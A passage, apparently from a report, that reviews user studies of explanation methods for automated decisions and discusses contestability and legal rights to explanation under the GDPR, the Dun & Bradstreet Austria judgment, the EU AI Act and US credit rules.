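An explanation can also help someone who makes decisions with a program's advice, such as a caseworker. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice ones with feedback. One group worked without help, and another saw a random forest's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. Four more groups saw all this and one kind of explanation each: similar cases, SHAP values, an anchor, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. To see who would follow bad advice, the researchers chose applications so that the model got only five of the eight right.

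The researchers expected SHAP values to lead to the best decisions, but no explanation met their strict significance threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by SHAP values (p = 0.035).

In a follow-up analysis, Cau and Spano separated the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. They conclude that counterfactuals increased reliance on the model when it was right. However, their accuracy figures suggest that the benefit was in helping people reject bad advice. When the model was wrong, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4, and when it was right, they left the odds almost unchanged. This effect is useful if it holds up, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

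Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP values. If a council chose explanations by asking caseworkers which were clearest, it might reject the kind that improved their decisions. The anchors showed no comparable benefit, but they summarised a random forest's outputs, so we cannot infer from this how caseworkers would use a real lending policy.

A second experiment tested whether ranges help more than single values. A point counterfactual gives one altered case, such as a house with 105 square metres of living space. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as 100 to 110 square metres. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, divided 236 people into four groups, who received interval counterfactuals, point counterfactuals, SHAP values or no explanation. There were three tasks:

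1. For 20 houses, participants saw a model's predicted price with its explanation and estimated the true price. Those with intervals made significantly smaller errors than those with no explanation. Those with point counterfactuals also made smaller errors, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079).
2. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing either. No group did significantly better than another.
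3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves. The interval group chose the model more often than the group with no explanation, but only when they could see all ten features. When three were hidden, the difference disappeared.

Röber and colleagues' claim that intervals are clearly superior for understanding the model is too strong. They found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation. Intervals did help people estimate house prices with the model's prediction in view, but they gave no significant advantage when people had to predict the model's output, which is a more direct test of understanding.

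Relying on the model was usually sensible here, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The study did not vary the model's quality, so we cannot tell whether intervals would also make people trust a bad model.

### Predicting a model and changing its output

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested separately whether people could predict a model's output and whether they could change it. Small neural networks classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features each. Participants saw explanations in the form of a surrogate decision tree, a surrogate weighted sum, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. Each of the 340 participants predicted 40 outputs, then tried to reverse the output in 40 cases by changing one feature. (The paper reports 27,600 trials, although 340 people with 80 trials each make 27,200.) The explanation was on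 the screen in some trials but not in others.

| Task | Tree | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation on screen | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output for wines, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the output for wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

While people could see the tree, it helped them predict mushrooms better than the weighted sum did, perhaps because the effects of a mushroom's features do not simply add up. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wines. People with the weighted sum did about as well when it was hidden. If people also apply the council's rules less accurately when they can't see them, Ben's letter should state the rule that excluded him, even if he read it earlier on the application form.

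The poor result for rules on reversing outputs may be due to the surrogate tree. People who had seen the tree made smaller edits, probably because they aimed just past the limits they remembered from it, but the network's own limits could be elsewhere. In simulations of participants with a cognitive model, edits that went further past the limit succeeded more often. Under the council's own rules, by contrast, lowering Ben's savings to exactly 16,000 is certain to work. For mushrooms, the tree and the weighted sum did not differ significantly on this task.

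Another 300 people failed a comprehension check at the start and did not take part. The percentages therefore describe people who could already read such explanations, and the general public would probably do worse.

### Shortening a justification

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested real justifications from xclingo, printed as indented English text. They compared the full text with two kinds of simplification. *Removal* deletes details that make no difference among the cases being considered. If every applicant lived in the council's area, for example, it could delete residence. *Clustering* merges alternatives that lead to the same conclusion, so that "water" and "mud" become "water or mud". For the subsidy, it could merge low income and disability benefit into one condition.

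Participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each type, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. The paper reports 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97: 19 saw full justifications, 19 saw justifications with clustering, 15 saw justifications with removal, and 44 saw justifications with both clustering and removal.

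People given clustered justifications, with or without removal, classified significantly more cases correctly than people given full ones. Removal alone made no significant difference to accuracy or speed, although an effect would be easy to miss with 15 people. The group given both changes was faster than the groups given full justifications or clustering alone, so Saribatur and colleagues credit removal with saving effort. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, despite the differences in accuracy.

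These results support giving people a simplified trace, but they do not show how much a full trace helps, because every group received some kind of justification. Both examples in each task belonged to the category people were learning, and participants later classified 82% of cases in that category correctly but only 70% of cases outside it. Someone who has seen only explanations of approvals may similarly find refusals harder to predict.

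The tasks also left out default negation, so they did not test whether people can tell a missing fact from one recorded as false.

### What stood in for the rules

In these experiments, how well informed participants felt was a poor guide to how well they performed. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, rules made participants feel that they understood the insulin app but did not improve their predictions. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals hard to understand but may have made better decisions with them.

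On other points the results conflict. Counterfactuals slightly improved predictions of the alcohol app but not of the house-price model. People found them more satisfying than causal explanations in one study and harder to read in another. Part of the reason may be that the studies compared them with very different things:

| Study | What people saw as the rule or reason | What the study measured |
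|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | A rule written by the researchers | Finding the deciding factor, predictions, own decisions, felt understanding |
| Warren and colleagues | One fact about the case, without the limit | Predictions, satisfaction, trust |
| Trapp and colleagues | The conditions of the rule that fired | Preference, ratings of language and content |
| Cau and Spano | An anchor for a random forest | Own decisions, reliance, effort |
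| Rawshan and colleagues | A surrogate tree for a neural network | Predicting and changing outputs |
| Saribatur and colleagues | A justification from xclingo | Predictions, speed, confidence |

Only Trapp and colleagues' smart-home study and Saribatur and colleagues' xclingo study took their explanations from rules that a program executes. The first did not test understanding and the second did not include counterfactuals, so neither shows whether Ben would predict his neighbour's decision better from the council's rules than from a counterfactual.

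The tasks were also simpler than many real decisions. Warren and colleagues, for instance, used only cases in which changing a single feature would reverse the outcome. Ana was refused on two grounds and needs to understand that removing only one is not enough. To test which explanation makes this clearer, researchers would have to give some people her full justification structure and others a counterfactual that changes both her income and her savings. They could then ask both groups what would happen if she changed only one.

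## Which kind of explanation lets a person challenge a decision, and what does the law require?

An explanation by rules usually gives people more to dispute than a counterfactual does, because it lists the facts, the rule and the exceptions behind the decision. A counterfactual can expose an error only if it concerns whatever went wrong. Proving that a model's decision is wrong often takes evidence that neither kind of explanation contains. European Union law requires an account of how a program actually reached its decision, and US law requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit.

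### Recourse and contestation

If Ben spends 2,000 of his savings and applies again, he is seeking recourse. *Contestation* means arguing that the council was wrong to refuse him and asking it to reverse that decision.

Huang and Grote point out that someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and trusts the organisation's advice, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects an error, which the organisation may prefer not to reveal. Counterfactuals for recourse must describe changes that people can make, such as reducing their savings, while those for contestation often involve features that people cannot change and that should not have counted, such as race or gender.

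Suppose Ben is a pensioner, but a clerk forgot to record it. "If you had been a pensioner, you would have got the subsidy" would alert him to the mistake, but a tool built for recourse would omit that explanation because it doesn't describe a change he could make.

### What Ben can dispute

Suppose Ben could receive either the justification structure for his refusal or the counterfactual "With savings of 16,000, you would have got the subsidy." The table compares what each would show him if something had gone wrong.

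| What went wrong | Justification structure | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact: he has 15,000, not 18,000 | The recorded figure of 18,000 | That there is an error, since he already has less than 16,000 |
| Misapplied rule: the limit applies only to later applications | Which rule the council applied, so he can look up when it took effect | Nothing |
| Missed exception: he is a pensioner | "No evidence of pensioner" | Nothing |
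| The rule itself: the limit is unfair | The rule, but no reasons for it | That 16,000 would have been low enough for him, but not whether this is a general limit |

The first row supports Wachter and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by identifying which outside facts mattered. But this depends on the wording, since "With savings 2,000 lower" leaves out the amount on file and would not have exposed the error.

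The justification structure does better in this table because the council decides by rules that Ben can read. The structure would help him less if the council had excluded him because of a fraud score from a learned model, which he could not check.

### Errors that a counterfactual does not expose

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision. The information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. They find that counterfactuals often fail to meet even this lenient standard, and they describe three kinds of case where this happens.

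The first is discrimination. A lawsuit over the rejection of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, challenged the use of personality tests in hiring for low-skilled service jobs. Behm's case needed the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test score. He would also have had to show that his illness caused the low score and was irrelevant to his work.

If more work experience would also have got him an interview, an employer could mention only that counterfactual without saying anything false. Huang and Grote therefore argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, not only the one that requires the smallest change. A rejected applicant who would have got the job if he were white has grounds for a challenge, even if one more year of experience would also have been enough.

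As with Ana's two grounds, discrimination may show up only when several features, such as race and gender, change together. With three yes-or-no features that should not affect the decision, there are 7 combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

In the second kind of case, a model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun. The counterfactual is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. This pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him grounds to object, but only if he knows enough medicine to recognise them.

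The third kind of case is a simple data error. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its file overstates her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but one about any other feature would not. Showing her the file would be easier and more reliable.

### When an explanation contradicts common sense

Wachter and colleagues did not establish when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to answer that question in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* by asking which evidence should persuade an organisation, under its own standards, to reverse a decision.

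Take the rule that excludes anyone with a fraud score above 0.8. Under their definitions, Ben's exclusion could be wrong in two ways:

- It is wrong in fact if Ben is not committing fraud. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision normatively contestable.
- It is wrong on the data if at most 80% of people with Ben's features commit fraud. The council's own threshold then gives it no reason to exclude him. They call this epistemically contestable.

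A decision that the data support can still be wrong about the person. If 90% of people with Ben's features commit fraud, the threshold justifies excluding all of them, including the 10% who don't.

An explanation that contradicts common sense may not show which decision is wrong, though many researchers hope such contradictions will reveal errors. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a deep decision tree trained on German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This counterfactual shows only that the tree treats two nearly identical requests differently, even though it seems absurd that asking for more money should help. If both requests should get the same decision, one decision is wrong, and it could be the approval.

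The example comes from a poor model. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70% of them. Better models may produce fewer such oddities.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove what follows from three kinds of conflict, assuming that the intuition itself is correct:

| Intuition | Conflicting explanation | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
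| Very similar people should get the same decision | A counterfactual very close to the person | A wrong decision about the person or someone similar |
| Raising a feature should never lower the score | A LIME weight with the opposite sign | A wrong score for the person or someone similar, but perhaps no wrong decision |
| Certain facts are reason enough for a decision | An anchor for the opposite decision that covers enough of the same cases | A wrong decision about the person or someone similar |

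The LIME result also requires that LIME's formula fits the model closely and that LIME varies the features independently.

A refusal can be correct despite such a conflict. Suppose each applicant has one feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying a loan, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. Its model instead approves only applicants between 0.25 and 0.75, so it refuses someone at 0.2 but approves someone at 0.26. Both should be refused, so the model's error is the approval.

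The third result in the table could be stronger. If a reason is enough for a grant and applies to Ben, refusing him was wrong, and he needs no anchor to prove it. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the decision is right despite the conflict, but the reason does not apply to the person concerned. This matters because people challenge rule-based decisions this way. For example, if the published policy exempts pensioners and Ben is one, the council was wrong to exclude him.

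### Evidence that can justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a model's decision.

**Equally good models disagree.** Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the council trains 100 such fraud models, and 70 would exclude Ben while 30 would not. If excluding him is right on the data, 30 models are wrong about him. If it is wrong, 70 are. A model drawn at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about Ben. In general:

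```
chance of error  ≥  the smaller of
                    (share of models that exclude him,
                     share of models that do not)
```

The argument assumes that Ben's data are correct and that the council has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The bound can never exceed 50%, so it can show serious doubt but not that a decision is probably wrong. By Huang and Grote's standard, that doubt could be enough to trigger a review. Whether it is enough for a reversal depends on how much doubt the council is willing to accept. Agreement between the models would not prove the decision right, since they could all make the same mistake.

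**The data are wrong.** If Ben proves that his file is wrong about his circumstances, and the model would not exclude him on the correct data, then his exclusion was a mistake. This assumes that the model itself is right, which the council can hardly deny while it relies on the model. To make this argument, Ben needs to see his file and run the model on corrected values, which is a counterfactual test that he chooses himself.

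**The model did not use relevant evidence.** A program may flag a student for cheating without using the student's early drafts and version history. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all available evidence. They support this with a theorem that adding evidence never increases the expected number of factually wrong decisions, provided that the predictions are the best possible both before and after the evidence is added.

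As stated, the theorem holds in general only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose 200 people have the same features and 162 of them, or 81%, commit fraud. With a threshold of 80%, the council excludes all 200 and is wrong about the 38 who are honest. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 100, with 79 people who commit fraud in the first and 83 in the second. The council now excludes only the second group. It wrongly excludes 17 honest people and fails to exclude 79 who commit fraud, for a total of 96 errors instead of 38.

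But a threshold of 80% makes sense only if excluding an honest person is four times as bad as missing a fraud. With errors weighted this way, considering new evidence reduces the total harm from 152 to 147, so the argument for considering it still holds.

New evidence is also hard to use, because the council has no model that includes it. Ben has to persuade a caseworker that the evidence changes the odds enough to alter the decision.

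### Letting people test the model themselves

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that organisations want to make correct decisions by their own standards. Huang and Grote think an organisation may have reasons to conceal its errors, so they want people to be able to search for evidence themselves. They propose letting each person query the model a limited number of times. Behm could have tested whether a better personality score would have changed the result, and then whether a different race would have. An employer could no longer satisfy him by saying only that he would have got the job with a PhD, which is true but useless to him.

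People who want to challenge a decision may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers who know the model, the law and earlier challenges help them. Queries have to be limited because people could use unlimited access to copy the model or infer private data. Case workers cost money, and people who learn how a model works may manipulate it. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

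*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a similar proposal in more detail. In one example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Stewart would allow 50 queries and require organisations to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. Regulators would make unannounced checks, because a company could make its test interface behave better than its real system.

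Three well-chosen queries could reveal the council's scoring formula, so Stewart's argument that the limit of 50 would prevent people from mapping the model is doubtful for models that simple.

Stewart also compared 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. For those with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. All four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

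These figures fit the argument but don't prove that people would win more cases if they were given access. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers tend to avoid cases they cannot prove, and challengers with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. The coding, which one person did, may also explain part of the result. In borderline cases, challengers counted as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims, and such claims are more likely to succeed anyway.

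### Reasons for the rule and records of the decision

None of this helps Ben if his file is correct and he objects that the savings limit is unfair. Henin and Le Métayer, whose work Brandes summarises, argue that an algorithmic decision is legitimate only if the organisation can justify it as well as explain it, and people can contest it.

Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than being able to inspect the algorithm does. This understanding would help Ben argue about the limit. It would help him less if the council convincingly defended the limit but had recorded his savings wrongly.

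Henin and Le Métayer also built an interactive tool, Algocate, that uses norms to produce evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues object that the tool requires a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. For the subsidy, someone would have to decide in advance whether reserving money for people with low savings outweighs Ben's need to repair his roof.

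This is a strong objection to having a program settle such disputes, but a weaker one to requiring normative justification at all. The council could publish its reasons for the limit without ranking every possible argument, and a person could weigh Ben's objection when he makes it.

A challenge also depends on what the organisation wrote down. Brandes argues that a decision record should let a reader explain the decision, see what it can and cannot be relied on for, work through it again, and challenge it. A challenger needs to know what the organisation decided, who decided it, what material they used, and which rule they applied and how. They also need to know the decision's scope, the conditions it depends on, and where and on what grounds they can object. Ben's justification structure gives the material and the rule, but not who is responsible or where he can appeal.

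Two of Brandes's invented records show how much a reader can learn from a record. In the first, a change to a clinical trial's main outcome counts as material if it came after enrolment began. The system classed a change as material even though it came before enrolment began. The record includes the rule and both dates, so a reader can reapply the rule and find the mistake.

The second record is false, because someone has rewritten a dissenting vote as agreement. A reader could discover this only by comparing the record with another source. The council's justification structures have the same weakness, since they take the recorded facts as given.

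### What the Court of Justice decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision rests on consent or is necessary for a contract, people have the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as may happen with public benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

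In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrets protected it from saying more. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" when calculating her score. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this explanation was not enough. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again.

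An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that CK should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. What the agency had told her seemed to be untrue, because the score it gave her indicated very good credit, while the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

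On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her see which of her personal data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An organisation must explain its calculation even when it is complex. The agency also had to explain why the score it gave CK differed from the actual assessment.

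The Court linked this duty directly to the ability to contest a decision, because people cannot effectively express their view or contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A separate part of Article 15 gives them access to their data so they can check whether the data are correct.

Under the judgment, the Vienna court could also find it sufficiently transparent, for profiling like CK's, to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows national courts to accept such counterfactual information but does not require them to, and it does not establish that one counterfactual is enough. One counterfactual alone hardly describes the procedure that the council actually applied, since very different policies can produce the same one. A statement of how much each relevant change would have mattered comes closer to describing it.

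An explanation by rules fits the Court's wording more easily if it is short. The council could give Ben the rule that excluded him, the facts it used and the exception it considered. Printing the whole heart failure program for a patient would probably fail the test, because few people could follow it. A surrogate tree or an anchor might be easy to understand, but it would describe the model's outputs and not necessarily the procedure behind them.

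Trade secrets do not justify an automatic refusal. If an organisation believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence they describe. The right to access one's own data is well established, and the right to express a point of view supports letting people submit new evidence. Their claim that people may query the model, or learn how many equally good models disagree, is more speculative, and the judgment requires neither. *Two Means to an End Goal (2025)* points out that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's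 law on online platforms, do not include guidelines for turning their provisions on explanation into requirements for systems.

### Article 86 and US credit refusals

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk AI systems listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, they can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 86* adds that the right applies only where other EU law does not already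 provide it.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet to the high-risk systems in the annex. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the list of later dates does not include the chapter that contains Article 86, so the article appears to be in force. However, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules on these systems until 2 December 2027, including the provision that classifies them as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. An organisation could therefore argue that none of these systems legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

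In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell them they can ask for those reasons. An applicant given a reason such as "high debt-to-income ratio" learns what counted against them, but not what ratio would have been acceptable. Stewart makes a similar criticism of notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Applicants cannot tell from these notices whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or whether correcting a disputed debt would change the decision.

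If the council's refusals followed the US model, Ana's letter might say "income too high" and "savings too high". Both reasons would be true, but she would not learn that either one alone was enough for a refusal, or that receiving disability benefit would have removed the income reason.
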